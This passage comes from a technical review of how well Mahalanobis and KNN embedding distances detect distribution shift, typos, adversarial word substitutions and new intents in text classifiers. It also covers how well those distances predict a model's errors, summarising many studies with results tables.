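Detection was weakest on SST-2, which has the shortest texts. At a threshold that flags 10% of clean sentences, the plain estimate caught 23% to 33% of the attacks on BERT. Yoo and colleagues suggest the short length may be why. By the dilution calculation, attacks on short texts should be easier to detect, because one damaged word should affect a short text's embedding more than a long one's. But that calculation may not apply here. An attacker stops once the prediction changes, so the amount of damage isn't fixed, and these classifiers don't necessarily average their token vectors.

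Later work didn't confirm that the robust estimate is a general improvement. When Vazhentsev and colleagues applied it to their text generators, the plain Mahalanobis distance did much better in question answering, including on shuffled questions. The robust estimate also performed poorly on the encoder's vectors when the ordinary texts were news articles from XSum, a summarization dataset. One possible reason is that reducing the dimensions removes the directions in which the vectors vary little, and shuffling may show up mainly there. DIME's modest advantage on random words gives this explanation some support, because DIME uses only the directions that such a reduction discards.

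### Why an attack may be easier to detect than a typo

In their main tests, Yoo and colleagues discarded every attack that failed to change the prediction. This matters because an input has to move in a particular way to change the prediction.

Suppose the means of two classes lie at −10 and +10 along one direction, with a standard deviation of 1 within each class and the decision boundary at 0. For a clean text from the class at −10, this direction adds 1 on average to the squared distance from the class mean. An attacker who replaces words until the prediction changes stops just past 0. The predicted class is now the one at +10, so the attacked text lies ten standard deviations from that class's mean, which adds about 100 to the squared distance. This is large compared with the standard deviation of the squared distance for clean texts, which is about 39 in 768 dimensions. A random typo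 is not chosen to change the prediction, and if it moves the text only from −10 to −9, the expected contribution rises only from 1 to 2.

In one of the paper's two other experiments that bear on this explanation, the attacker continued past the boundary until the classifier gave the wrong class a probability above 90%. The robust estimate's AUROC fell from 97.7% to 94.7% for one attack on BERT, and from 97.2% to 92.0% for another on RoBERTa. The drops are modest, but a probability of 90% isn't far past the boundary. In the example, a text reaches that probability at 0.11, still almost ten standard deviations from the mean.

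In the other experiment, Yoo and colleagues also counted failed attempts, and detection fell sharply for the two attacks that usually failed on news headlines. The stricter one changed BERT's prediction only 5% of the time on AG-News, so nearly all the added texts were failures. These texts are closer to random noise in that they weren't chosen for their effect on the prediction. The comparison isn't exact, since some failed attempts are nearly identical to the clean text, and no detector could be expected to tell them apart.

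Random noise can also be easier to detect than an attack, because an attacker limits the changes so that a reader won't notice them, while the errors in a bad scan have no such limit. The argument therefore applies more to a few typos in a readable message than to a page of garbled characters.

### Misspellings chosen to fool a classifier

Among these papers, only Yoo and colleagues test character noise directly, in a small experiment in their appendix. They used 3,000 texts altered by an earlier attack method that changes characters instead of whole words, with the same scores and classifiers as before. The table compares the AUROCs, in per cent, with the lowest ones for word substitutions on the same texts and classifier.

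| Classifier and texts | Misspellings, plain | Word attacks, plain (lowest) | Misspellings, robust | Word attacks, robust (lowest) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, IMDB | 90.2 | 92.4 | 91.0 | 95.2 |
| RoBERTa, IMDB | 89.6 | 93.1 | 92.9 | 97.2 |
| BERT, AG-News | 89.9 | 92.0 | 90.9 | 95.4 |
| RoBERTa, AG-News | 77.5 | 91.2 | 91.0 | 93.9 |

The misspellings were harder to detect than any of the word attacks in all four cases, but the distances still detected them much better than chance. Mahalanobis scores can therefore detect at least some misspelt text. This is weak evidence about ordinary typos, however, because the attacker chose these misspellings for their effect on the classifier, and the score used that classifier's own vectors. A monitor that uses a general-purpose embedding model wouldn't have this advantage.

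### Distances between neighbouring words

No comparable experiment used the KNN distance, but one paper tested a related quantity, local intrinsic dimensionality, on adversarial prompts. This can be estimated from how quickly the distances to a point's successive neighbours grow. *Geometry-Guided Adversarial Prompt Detection via Curvature and Local Intrinsic Dimension* (2025) was based on the idea that each word of an adversarial prompt might lie in a region of unusually high dimensionality. It estimated the dimensionality at each word from RoBERTa's vectors, using the other words in the prompt as neighbours, and averaged the estimates over the prompt.

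The average didn't distinguish adversarial prompts from harmless ones. Most of the nearest neighbours were punctuation and common words such as "the", which occur in both kinds of prompt. The neighbours came from the prompt itself rather than a reference set, so this doesn't test a KNN monitor. But a monitor that compares single token vectors could have the same problem, since most of its neighbours could also be common tokens.

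### Typos inside a language model

Typos can leave clear traces inside a model even if they don't show up in its pooled embedding. Suresh, Stanley and colleagues (2026), in *At the Edge of Understanding*, looked for such traces with sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns to rebuild a model's token vectors from a large set of directions, called features, using only a few at a time. Suresh and colleagues expected unusual inputs to activate more features, to be rebuilt less accurately, or both.

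The best-controlled experiment used a small GPT-2-style model trained from scratch on simple children's stories without typos. Each character was a separate token and typos didn't change a word's length, so the misspelt text had the same number of tokens as the clean text. The number of different features active in a story rose almost in proportion to the share of misspelt words. When every word had a typo, the sixth of the model's eight layers activated nearly 30% more features than it did for clean text.

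The second experiment used Llama 3.1 8B, an openly available model from 2024, and questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. Suresh and colleagues put typos in 5% to 75% of the words and examined layer 19. The number of active features rose again. Part of this rise may have a simpler cause. Llama's tokenizer often splits a misspelt word into more pieces, and more tokens can activate more features even if each token is ordinary. The earlier experiment ruled out this cause for the small model, but it remains possible for Llama.

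The typos also made the models' answers less accurate. With typos in only 5% of the words, Llama's accuracy fell from 66.7% to 51.0%. The accuracy of GPT-5-thinking-nano, a reasoning model from 2025, fell from 91.3% to 86.5%, although most of its reasoning traces suggested it had recognised the typos.

These results show that noise can be detected inside a model, but not that a distance monitor would detect it. Suresh and colleagues count features in each token's vector, before any pooling, and averaging the vectors could dilute an extra feature that appears at only a few tokens. Their combined "energy score" gives extra weight to features that are rarely active in the training data. Part of it multiplies each feature's activation by log((1 − p)/p), where p is the share of training examples in which the feature is active. A feature active in half of the examples has a weight of 0, and one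 active in 1% has a weight of 4.6.

### A graded test on brain recordings

The experiment missing for text has been done on brain recordings. *OOD Detection for EEG-based Machine Learning in High-Risk Environments* uses clean two-second recordings from two hospital collections, TUAB and CAUEEG, and copies damaged in five ways, four of which are applied at three levels of severity. A classifier turns each recording into a vector by averaging features over time, much as a text encoder averages over tokens. The score is the Mahalanobis distance, computed with class means.

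| Damage, from mild to severe | AUROC, TUAB | AUROC, CAUEEG |
|---|---|---|
| Different reference electrode (three schemes, in no order) | 0.851, 0.794, 0.786 | 0.925, 0.845, 0.861 |
| Channels shuffled (10%, 50%, 100%) | 0.583, 0.741, 0.775 | 0.604, 0.763, 0.799 |
| Higher sampling rate (125, 150, 200 Hz) | 0.548, 0.594, 0.654 | 0.544, 0.586, 0.640 |
| Fast components removed (above 45, 30, 15 Hz) | 0.500, 0.506, 0.541 | 0.501, 0.505, 0.519 |
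| Slow components removed (below 2, 4, 8 Hz) | 0.348, 0.321, 0.285 | 0.263, 0.252, 0.153 |

The distance rises with the severity of some kinds of damage, barely reacts to another, and falls as the last kind gets worse, so more heavily damaged recordings look more normal. The damage is still detectable. On TUAB, a detector based on a generative model of the signal had AUROCs of 0.604, 0.749 and 0.872 for the same three filters.

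This is the strongest evidence in these studies that a Mahalanobis score can become steadily more wrong as damage increases, and the effect occurred in both collections. It doesn't show which kinds of text noise, if any, behave like the filter. Testing only one kind of damage could have produced almost any result in the table, so a text experiment would also need several kinds of noise to support a general claim.

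At least one version of the score can miss even pure noise. Sjögren and Trygg report that Mahalanobis distances with class means failed completely to detect images of random pixels on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small clothing images. Maciejewski and colleagues, using other image features, had found that the score separated random noise perfectly.

### The record for character noise and for token noise

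The only direct evidence on character noise comes from deliberate misspellings used to attack two old classifiers. The plain estimate gave AUROCs from 77.5% to 90.2% on these, probably higher than it would reach on random typos in readable messages. None of these studies measured either distance on random typos or scanning errors, so it is still unknown whether such noise makes text look more normal to a current embedding model. The mechanisms make this reversal possible, and the brain recordings show one in other data.

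For token noise, there is good evidence that the Mahalanobis distance can detect completely shuffled sentences in translation models from around 2020, and weaker evidence that it misses random words in a small recurrent network. The word attacks were also mostly detectable, but they too were selected for their effect on a classifier. The largest gap in the evidence is for dropped words, which none of these papers scored with either distance. Tao and colleagues' results suggest that dropped words may be harder for a monitor to detect than wrong characters.

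## Which shifts do the distances detect?

Both distances have detected other shifts much better than noise. They have worked best on new classes, such as requests that an assistant doesn't support, when the encoder was trained to classify the reference texts. With the same encoder, they can miss a change of source or style almost completely.

### New intents in 2021

*Revisiting Mahalanobis Distance for Transformer-Based Out-of-Domain Detection* thoroughly tested the detection of new classes with the encoders of its time. The task was to recognise requests whose intent, or purpose, didn't occur in the training data. The CLINC dataset (also called CLINC150) has 1,000 out-of-domain (OOD) test requests. ROSTD has 12 known intents, and its OOD requests are mostly vague, subjective or overemotional. SNIPS has only seven intents and no OOD requests, so the researchers withheld some intents at random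 to serve as OOD classes.

They fine-tuned RoBERTa to classify the known intents and scored each request by its Mahalanobis distance, using class means. They compared this score with the classifier's confidence (its highest class probability) and with a likelihood ratio between two language models, one trained on ordinary requests and the other on requests with added noise. The likelihood ratio had been the best method for such data. The table gives AUROCs in per cent.

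| Dataset | Mahalanobis distance | Classifier confidence | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLINC150 | 98.4 | 97.1 | 91.4 |
| ROSTD | 99.8 | 99.3 | 97.7 |
| SNIPS | 97.6 | 95.3 | 83.5 |

The distance outperforms the likelihood ratio by a wide margin on two of the datasets, but it outperforms the same classifier's confidence score by only 0.5 to 2.3 AUROC points. The second gain is smaller than the abstract's claim of a wide margin over other methods suggests. A small gain in AUROC can still matter at a fixed threshold. On CLINC150, with a threshold that accepts 95% of known requests, the distance let through 7.3% of the unsupported ones, compared with 12.5% for the confidence score.

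The encoder mattered more than the distance formula. With an older convolutional network on SNIPS, the Mahalanobis distance had an AUROC of 87.1%, worse than the 93.7% from the network's confidence scores.

The paper attributes this to fine-tuning, which makes the known intents compact. On CLINC150, the cosine between two class means averaged 0, so the means were roughly perpendicular, and each was about 19.75 long. The cosine between a request and its class mean averaged 0.96. These figures imply that two class means are about 19.75 × √2 ≈ 28 apart, and that a request whose vector has the same length lies about 19.75 × √(2 − 2 × 0.96) ≈ 5.6 from its own mean. An unsupported request halfway between two means is about 14 from each, or 2.5 times as far as a typical known request is from its own mean.

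The Mahalanobis distance can magnify this difference. After fine-tuning, known requests vary mainly along about as many directions as there are classes, and hardly at all along the rest. Unsupported requests also vary along those remaining directions, where even small differences add a lot to the distance. The researchers saw this pattern in the fine-tuned RoBERTa, but not in RoBERTa before fine-tuning or in the convolutional network.

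Compact classes don't help if a new request falls inside one of them. CLINC150 has an intent for sending text messages, and the monitor wrongly accepted "read my friend's text message". The paper calls such close pairs the greatest challenge. Some of the other errors came from the dataset, which labels a request for today's weather forecast as out-of-distribution even though weather is a known intent.

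### Frozen and fine-tuned features

These tests contained new intents, but no deliberate change of source or style. In 2021, Arora and colleagues compared semantic and non-semantic shifts using perplexity and classifier confidence, but not the distances. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2023) tested the distances on both kinds of shift in *Fine-Tuning Deteriorates General Textual Out-of-Distribution Detection by Distorting Task-Agnostic Features*, using eight pairs of in-distribution (ID) and out-of-distribution (OOD) datasets.

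Four pairs have a non-semantic shift. Two combine film reviews from SST-2 and IMDB, with each collection serving once as the reference set. The other two do the same with tweets and Wikipedia comments, where the task is to recognise toxic texts. The remaining four pairs have a semantic shift. They use withheld topics from the news collections AGNews and News Category, and unsupported requests from ROSTD and CLINC.

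Chen and colleagues tested RoBERTa-base both frozen (as pre-trained) and fine-tuned on the labelled reference texts. They used the last layer's vector for the start-of-text marker as the embedding. The Mahalanobis distance used class means, and the KNN distance was the average over the ten nearest neighbours. FPR95 here is the share of OOD texts that pass. Each number is a percentage averaged over four pairs.

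| Score | Non-semantic AUROC | Non-semantic FPR95 | Semantic AUROC | Semantic FPR95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis, frozen | 93.3 | 29.9 | 74.2 | 70.7 |
| KNN, frozen | 92.7 | 28.7 | 78.7 | 63.9 |
| Mahalanobis, fine-tuned | 72.3 | 81.0 | 88.5 | 33.9 |
| KNN, fine-tuned | 72.6 | 81.0 | 89.5 | 32.8 |

Detection depended heavily on the choice of features and little on the choice between the two distances. With SST-2 as the reference set, the Mahalanobis distance missed 0.01% of the IMDB reviews on frozen features and 91.28% on fine-tuned features. Fine-tuning hurt detection with the Mahalanobis distance in all four non-semantic pairs and helped in all four semantic pairs.

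The miss rates vary widely around these averages. On fine-tuned features, the Mahalanobis distance missed 1% of the unsupported requests in ROSTD and 12% in CLINC, but 58% of the new topics in News Category and 64% in AGNews. On frozen features, it missed 44% of the Wikipedia comments when tweets were the reference set, and 74% of the tweets when the comments were the reference set.

The strong result for frozen features also depended on the encoder. Frozen BERT-base and RoBERTa-large had average FPR95s of 60.6% and 58.7% on the non-semantic pairs, about twice that of RoBERTa-base. Fine-tuning raised these to 85.1% and 83.3%. The trade-off appeared in all three models, but only frozen RoBERTa-base was good at detecting non-semantic shift.

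### What fine-tuning removes

Chen and colleagues attribute the trade-off to features that are useless for the classification task. To test this, they saved copies of RoBERTa at several points while fine-tuning it on SST-2, and trained small classifiers, called probes, on the embeddings from each copy. One probe predicted sentence length, and the other predicted whether two neighbouring words had been swapped. As fine-tuning went on, the model classified film reviews more accurately, but both probes became less accurate and the AUROC for detecting IMDB reviews fell.

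This is only a correlation, but another experiment supports the explanation. If losing general features causes the damage, preserving them should reduce it. The most effective way to preserve them was to train only the final classification layer first and then fine-tune the whole model. This lowered the average non-semantic FPR95 from 80.95% to 60.26%, but raised the semantic average from 33.89% to 41.59%. Even so, the frozen model missed only half as many texts with a non-semantic shift as this model did.

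The damage must involve more than shrinking the unused features. Suppose texts from a new source lie 5 units from the reference mean along a direction in which the reference texts have a variance of 1. This adds 25 to their squared Mahalanobis distance. If fine-tuning shrinks every embedding tenfold along that direction, the gap becomes 0.5 and the variance 0.01, so the contribution is still 0.5²/0.01 = 25. The contribution falls only if the gap shrinks by a larger factor than the reference texts' standard deviation. With a gap of 0.5 and a variance of 0.25, it falls to 1.

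Shrinkage alone would hide the gap from the KNN distance, which doesn't rescale directions. But after fine-tuning, the Mahalanobis and KNN distances missed almost exactly the same share of texts with a non-semantic shift. This suggests that the two sources overlap in the fine-tuned features, although a strongly regularised covariance matrix could also make the two distances behave alike. Chen and colleagues' plots of the embeddings also seem to show an overlap.

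### Does "non-semantic shift" include noise?

The benchmarks don't show that frozen features will detect typos. Although noise usually counts as a non-semantic shift, none of the eight pairs contains text with added noise. The texts with a non-semantic shift come from other websites or other kinds of writer.

The datasets also differ greatly in text length. SST-2 reviews average 19 tokens and IMDB reviews 230, while tweets average 17 and Wikipedia comments 68. Chen and colleagues note that length alone distinguishes the IMDB reviews well. Noise changes length far less. For example, dropping 10% of the words from a 20-word review leaves 18 words.

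Their tests with texts from other tasks suggest that length may contribute a good deal to detection. They used 20 Newsgroups, whose texts average 289 tokens, and SST-2 as reference sets, and tested each against the other and against five more collections with averages between 10 and 48 tokens. With 20 Newsgroups as the reference set, the texts in every OOD collection were much shorter, and the Mahalanobis distance on frozen features missed 0.01% of them. With SST-2, whose texts are about as long as those in most of the OOD collections, it missed 35.79%. The two reference sets also differ in subject and style, so this comparison can't isolate the effect of length.

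A change of source may also be easier to detect because it probably shifts many texts in the same direction, while scattered typos may not.

The probe for swapped words is the closest thing to a noise test in the paper, since one swap is light token noise. Its falling accuracy suggests that fine-tuning on a classification task removes traces of wrong word order. The deployed classifier's own embeddings may therefore be unreliable for detecting token noise. The frozen embeddings may not work either. The probe used 100,000 labelled sentences to learn which directions indicate a swap. A distance uses no such labels, and it failed on Saghir's hateful tweets, where a trained classifier did better.

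### Using both sets of features

An operator rarely knows which shift will come, so Chen and colleagues proposed a score called GNOME that combines the two kinds of features:

1. Compute the Mahalanobis distance of a text on the frozen features and on the fine-tuned features.
2. From each distance, subtract its mean over held-out ID texts, and divide by its standard deviation over the same texts.
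3. Average the two results.

Without the second step, the distance with the larger values would dominate the average. GNOME had an average FPR95 of 36.9% on the non-semantic pairs and 36.1% on the semantic ones. In each case, it did slightly worse than its better component but far better than its worse one. Its main drawback is that it requires running a second model on every text.

Averaging the two distances can hide the effect of noisy text, which the paper did not test. If typos move a text one standard deviation farther away in the fine-tuned features and one standard deviation closer in the frozen ones, the two changes cancel and GNOME gives the text an ordinary score. Monitoring each distance separately, for both increases and decreases, would preserve the signal, but each extra alarm adds false alarms unless the operator raises the thresholds.

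### Larger frozen models

Frozen features are weak on new classes, which is a practical problem because many monitors have no labels for fine-tuning. Newer models have reduced this weakness. *Scaling Pretrained Representations Enables Label-Free Out-of-Distribution Detection Without Fine-Tuning* (Barkley, Culbertson and Fridovich-Keil, 2026) covers 59 pairings of a frozen model with a task, 51 involving images and eight involving text.

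Barkley and colleagues compared the Mahalanobis distance with their own method, ReSCOPED, which trains a small extra network on the reference embeddings to learn how they are distributed around each point. The Mahalanobis distance used a single mean. For text, they used BERT and three sizes of Qwen3, a family of language models from 2025, and averaged the token vectors to get each embedding. One task was to detect unsupported requests in CLINC150. The other used SST film reviews as the reference set and texts from other collections as OOD inputs. The table gives AUROCs in per cent.

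| Frozen model | CLINC150, Mahalanobis | CLINC150, ReSCOPED | SST, Mahalanobis | SST, ReSCOPED |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 79.1 | 81.5 | 96.5 | 80.2 |
| Qwen3, 0.6 billion parameters | 85.6 | 85.6 | 93.9 | 76.4 |
| Qwen3, 1.7 billion parameters | 86.7 | 86.1 | 93.4 | 87.6 |
| Qwen3, 4 billion parameters | 90.3 | 90.0 | 95.1 | 94.9 |

Barkley and colleagues conclude that as models get larger, detection improves and the choice of detector matters less. The results for new intents support both claims. On SST, ReSCOPED caught up with the Mahalanobis distance, but the Mahalanobis distance didn't improve, and no Qwen3 model matched the much older BERT.

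The image results have a similar pattern. In telling CIFAR-100 images from CIFAR-10 ones, the Mahalanobis distance had an AUROC of 86.4% with the small version of the image model DINOv3 and 97.0% with the large version. For house numbers, which look nothing like the CIFAR-10 photographs, the AUROC fell from 99.7% with the small version to 98.3% with the large one. Larger models thus helped most with new classes that resemble the old ones, and made little difference where detection was already good.

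The paper's claim that strong frozen models rival or outperform methods that use fine-tuning and class labels is too broad for text. The fine-tuned models in its comparison are versions of BERT adapted without intent labels, and the best of them reached 82.1% on CLINC150. RoBERTa fine-tuned on labelled intents reached 98.4% in 2021. The two tests aren't identical, but the gap of eight points suggests that labelled fine-tuning has a considerable advantage for detecting new intents. Models larger than 4 billion parameters might close it. None of the 59 pairings tested noisy text, so the improvement with size may not extend to typos.

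### Can an operator predict which encoder will work?

Ideally, an operator would choose an encoder by examining the reference embeddings before any drift occurs. Janiak and colleagues looked for a way to do this with image models. Classification accuracy was a poor guide, since models more than ten points apart in accuracy often differed little in detection performance. Local intrinsic dimensionality and the distribution of variance within each class, the two geometric properties already mentioned, were better guides.

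The local intrinsic dimensionality, m, comes from the distances r₁, r₂, ..., r₅₀ between an embedding and its 50 nearest neighbours:

m = −1 / (average of log(rⱼ / r₅₀) over the 50 neighbours)

The 25th neighbour is typically about half as far away as the 50th if the data vary along one direction, and about 93% as far away if they vary along ten. When the distances are nearly equal, the logarithms of their ratios are close to zero, so m is large. Janiak and colleagues average m over the reference set.

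To measure how quickly the variance within classes declines from one direction to the next, they sort the eigenvalues of the shared covariance matrix from largest to smallest and fit a straight line to their logarithms. The steepness of this line, |s|, is the rate of decline. If each eigenvalue is 1% smaller than the one before, |s| is about 0.01.

Across the image models, the Mahalanobis distance tended to detect OOD inputs better when the product m|s| was lower. For example, with m = 20, an encoder with |s| = 0.01 (a product of 0.2) should do better than one with |s| = 0.02 (a product of 0.4). A plausible reason is that a steep decline makes the distance weight some directions far more heavily than others. Ordinary inputs then get very different scores depending on which directions they deviate in, and their scores overlap more with those of OOD inputs.

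Janiak and colleagues also used the product to adjust the embeddings. They divided each embedding by its length raised to a power β, where β = 0 leaves it unchanged and β = 1 gives every embedding the same length. For each model, they chose β from the reference data by following how m|s| changed. The average FPR95 fell slightly, from 37.2% for the unchanged embeddings to 36.0% with β = 1 and 35.3% with the chosen values. The procedure usually selects the β with the highest product, although a low product is better when comparing models. Janiak and colleagues acknowledge that a relation between models need not hold within one model.

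This method has further limits for text monitors. Computing |s| requires class labels, which a label-free monitor lacks. Both properties also describe only the reference set, so for a given encoder they make the same prediction about every shift. But Chen and colleagues found that detection varied between shifts. With SST-2 as the reference set, frozen RoBERTa detected almost all IMDB reviews but missed over a third of the texts from other tasks.

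### Layer, pooling and training seed

Even with one frozen encoder, the choice of embedding changes which shifts the distance can detect. Chen and colleagues compared three embeddings from RoBERTa-base, again using the Mahalanobis distance. The numbers are average FPR95s in per cent.

| Embedding | Non-semantic shift | Semantic shift |
|---|---|---|
| Start marker, last layer | 29.9 | 70.7 |
| Average of tokens, last layer | 36.1 | 56.4 |
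| Average of tokens, first and last layers | 36.0 | 47.5 |

Averaging the tokens made the monitor somewhat worse at detecting a change of source but much better at detecting new classes. Adding the first layer improved the detection of new classes again, without making the monitor any worse at detecting a change of source. One possible reason is that first-layer vectors contain little information from the surrounding words, so they still reflect the individual words, and new topics bring new words. By the same reasoning, an early layer might represent the odd fragments that typos produce more clearly, before later layers use the context to correct them. This comparison didn't include typos, and it covered only the first and last layers, so it doesn't show which layer is best.

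Fine-tuning adds another source of variation because its result depends on the random seed, which sets, for example, the order of the training examples. A frozen encoder gives the same means and covariance matrix every time it processes the same reference texts.

*Revisiting Mahalanobis Distance for Transformer-Based Out-of-Domain Detection* reports that, over ten runs on CLINC150, Mahalanobis distance had an AUROC of 98.4 ± 0.1%, compared with 97.1 ± 0.6% for classifier confidence. The share of unsupported requests that passed varied more between runs, at 7.3 ± 1.1%. On SNIPS, this share was 11.2 ± 10.5%, but the withheld intents also changed between runs, and some were much easier to confuse with the known intents than others.

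These figures apply only to new intents, and Chen and colleagues averaged over five seeds without reporting how much the seeds differed, so it is unclear how stable non-semantic detection is after fine-tuning. It could well be less stable, because fine-tuning trains the model to separate the known classes, and two runs can do this equally well while treating style or spelling differently. After every retraining, an operator has to recompute the reference statistics and the threshold. The operator should also rescore a fixed set of damaged texts, because the monitor can stop detecting them even when accuracy on the main task is good.

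### Near and far

Researchers often say that the distances detect far-OOD inputs and struggle with near ones. How near an input is depends on the reference set. In *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts*, Claros Olivares and Brockmeier (2025) used a separate encoder, CLIP, to sort OOD image datasets into near, middle and far groups. Images of house numbers were in the middle group when the reference set was CIFAR-10 and in the far group when it was Tiny ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet. A collection of photographed places was in a nearer group for Tiny ImageNet than for CIFAR-10.

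Which shifts the distances detect also depends on the features. IMDB and SST-2 both consist of film reviews, but they lie far apart in frozen RoBERTa's embeddings and largely overlap after fine-tuning. Claros Olivares and Brockmeier likewise conclude that the learned feature space largely determines how well detection works. Human readability therefore doesn't predict noisy text's distance in a particular encoder's embeddings.

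### The conditions together

In the table, the share "missed" is the FPR95 of the Mahalanobis distance. The RoBERTa results are from 2023 and use the start marker's vector.

| Condition | Frozen features | Features trained on the task |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic shift: unsupported requests | RoBERTa missed 31–73%. The largest Qwen3 model tested had an AUROC of 90.3% on CLINC150. | RoBERTa missed 1–12%. |
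| Semantic shift, near: new topics in the same news collection | RoBERTa missed 88–90%. | RoBERTa missed 58–64%. |
| Non-semantic shift: new source, style and length | RoBERTa missed under 2% of film reviews, but 44–74% of tweets and Wikipedia comments. | RoBERTa missed 48–96%. |
| Both shifts, far: texts from other tasks | RoBERTa missed 18% on average. | RoBERTa missed 32% on average. |
| Coherent displacement | A repeated string sharply changed averaged embeddings in Kornhardt and colleagues' tests, which used another measure. | Sjögren and Trygg's small tagger detected tweets well. |
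| Scattered displacement | Light shuffling barely changed the same measure. | The same tagger detected random words poorly. |
| Random typos and dropped words | No direct test of either distance. | No direct test; deliberate misspellings were mostly detectable in two old classifiers. |

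## Does a larger distance mean more errors?

A monitor that reliably detects a shift may still be a poor guide to whether the model has become less accurate. The model's answer can be right or wrong whether the embedding is near the reference set or far from it. Noisy text can produce all four combinations, as in these examples for the airline's assistant.

| | The answer is right | The answer is wrong |
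|---|---|---|
| Near | "chnage my flight to Friday" goes to the flight-change team, because the model has learned to treat "chnage" as "change". | "refnd for my cancelled flight" goes to the cancellation team, because without the word "refund" it resembles an ordinary cancellation. |
| Far | A scanner inserts the same stray symbol after every word of a refund request, but the assistant still recognises "refund". | A scan is so garbled that the assistant can only guess. |

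A large distance is a good warning of errors only if nearly all texts are either near and right or far and wrong.

If an assistant answers 95% of messages correctly with or without typos, and the typos leave the distances unchanged, the monitor raises no alarm and none is needed. In an experiment that treats noisy texts as OOD, the monitor would get an AUROC of 0.5, which would count as a failure, even though an alarm would mostly have sent correct answers to human reviewers. Li and colleagues make a similar point about images. People often want a model to handle noisy pictures rather than flag them, and good design makes a model's predictions insensitive to such changes. This makes the noise harder to detect for any detector that relies on those predictions.

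The dangerous inputs are those that are close to the reference data but that the model still gets wrong. In Suresh and colleagues' tests, typos in only 5% of the words made Llama much less accurate, but it is unknown whether a distance monitor would have flagged the text. The refund example shows how a monitor could miss such errors.

The monitor may also use a different encoder from the model that answers. An embedding model trained to ignore typos can place a misspelt message very close to the clean version, while an older classifier mislabels the misspelt one. If the encoder is sensitive to typos and the classifier is robust to them, the operator gets alarms about messages that the classifier labels correctly.

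### Distances and wrong answers

In *SHIFT-JEV*, Saeed, Kumar and colleagues (2026) tested whether the KNN distance predicts a language model's errors. Their models choose one answer from a list, such as the possible intents of a customer's message, and give each option a probability. The main tests used Qwen3 models with 0.6 billion and 4 billion parameters, fine-tuned on four tasks that included news topics and film reviews. They computed each embedding by averaging the final layer's token vectors over the input text, without the list of options. Inputs from the four tasks formed the reference set.

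The system withholds an answer if its risk score is too high. The score comes from a logistic regression, which weights several signals to estimate the probability of an error. These signals include the highest option probability and the gap between it and the second highest. Saeed and colleagues fitted the weights on ordinary inputs and on two other datasets that stood in for unknown shifts.

The KNN distance was deliberately left out of the score because a regression fitted to only two examples of a shift would learn that models usually get distant inputs wrong. That was true for some shifts, such as a switch to banking requests with 77 possible intents, but not for an easy set of requests with new classes, or for general-knowledge questions that resembled the reference inputs but that the models confidently got wrong.

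Their ablations support this decision. With distances as the only signals, the AUROC for separating wrong answers from right ones was 54% for the smaller model and 50% for the larger. With scores based mainly on the option probabilities, it was 75–76% and 80–81%.

Adding distances to the other signals didn't help either. Saeed and colleagues set targets of 10% and 20% for the error rate among answered inputs and counted how often the system exceeded them. With two targets, nine kinds of shifted data and three training runs, each model had 54 tests. With distances in the score, the smaller model exceeded its target 18 times and the larger one 14 times, compared with 16 and 9 in the final design. The difference for the smaller model is too small to mean much, especially since the tests share many inputs.

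The final design instead uses distance to choose which risk threshold to apply. If an input's distance is within the 95th percentile for a known kind of data, the system applies the threshold for that data. Otherwise it treats the input as unknown and applies the stricter of two thresholds, one set on ordinary inputs and the other on the stand-in datasets.

Routing changed very little. With the larger model and a 10% target, it reduced the share of inputs answered from 60.4% to 60.1%, and the system exceeded its target in 6 of 27 tests with or without it. Applying the stricter threshold to every input, regardless of distance, reduced the share answered to 52.7%, and the system exceeded its target in only two tests. Saeed and colleagues noticed this result only in a later analysis, so they treat it as unconfirmed.

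One reason is that the stricter threshold was often the same as the ordinary one, so routing inputs to it changed nothing. But the drop to 52.7% shows that the thresholds did differ in some runs, and that most of the answers the stricter one would have withheld were for inputs with ordinary distances. Five of the nine kinds of shifted data reused ordinary texts with different class frequencies or different options, so their distances were unlikely to stand out. In a further test, Saeed and colleagues removed the correct option from the list, which made every possible answer wrong but left the text and its distance unchanged.

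The distance was much better at detecting that a whole stream had changed. With the larger model, a running total of unusually large distances raised an alarm in 98% of the streams that switched to new domains, after 11 inputs on average, and in 98% of those that switched to new classes, after six. The alarm came sooner for new classes, although the model's accuracy was only five points lower on them than on ordinary inputs, compared with 20 to 35 points lower on new domains. None of these experiments included typos or dropped words.

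### Changes in class frequency

The same running total missed nearly every change in how often each class occurs. Saeed and colleagues resampled ordinary news articles so that some topics were 10 or 100 times as common as others. Detectors based on embeddings or on the model's confidence raised an alarm in at most 1% of these streams. The individual articles were still ordinary, so their distances stayed in the usual range.

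A change in the mix of messages can lower accuracy considerably, even when no single message looks unusual. Suppose the airline's assistant answers 70% of refund requests correctly and 95% of all other messages. When refund requests are 5% of the messages, overall accuracy is about 94%. If they rise to 60% after a strike, accuracy falls to 80%.

A simple test on the model's predictions worked far better. It compares the predicted class frequencies over the last 50 inputs with the usual ones. It detected 95% of the changes with the smaller model and 99% with the larger one, after about 36 inputs. It also raised false alarms in 6% and 10% of unchanged streams, more than the intended 5%.

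These alarms didn't measure harm either. The larger model was right 91.3% of the time at an imbalance of 10 to 1 and 87.4% at 100 to 1, compared with an average of 91.4% on the four original tasks. The 91.4% average is only a rough baseline because it includes tasks harder than news topics.

### Harmless and harmful shifts

*When to Trust a PFN* (Nguyen, Bergström and colleagues, 2026) compared drift alarms with harm on 14 datasets. The models, TabPFN and TabICL, classify the rows of a table and take labelled rows as part of their input, so they need no retraining for a new table. Half the datasets were ordinary tables, and half contained embeddings of images or texts. A shift counted as harmful if it lowered accuracy by more than 4.8 points.

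The alarm thresholds allowed false alarms on 5% of unchanged batches. For seven of the datasets, this table shows the percentage of shifted batches (128 inputs each) that raised an alarm.

| Dataset | Drop in accuracy, points | Mahalanobis alarms | KNN alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult (income records) | −9.4 (accuracy rose) | 100% | 100% |
| Amazon (review texts) | 1.5 | 29% | 22% |
| CelebA (photographs of faces) | 4.5 | 100% | 100% |
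| CivilComments (comment texts) | 7.4 | 32% | 100% |
| Waterbirds (photographs of birds) | 11.6 | 18% | 97% |
| CIFAR (photographs of objects) | 12.4 | 55% | 10% |
| Covertype (land records) | 83.5 | 100% | 100% |

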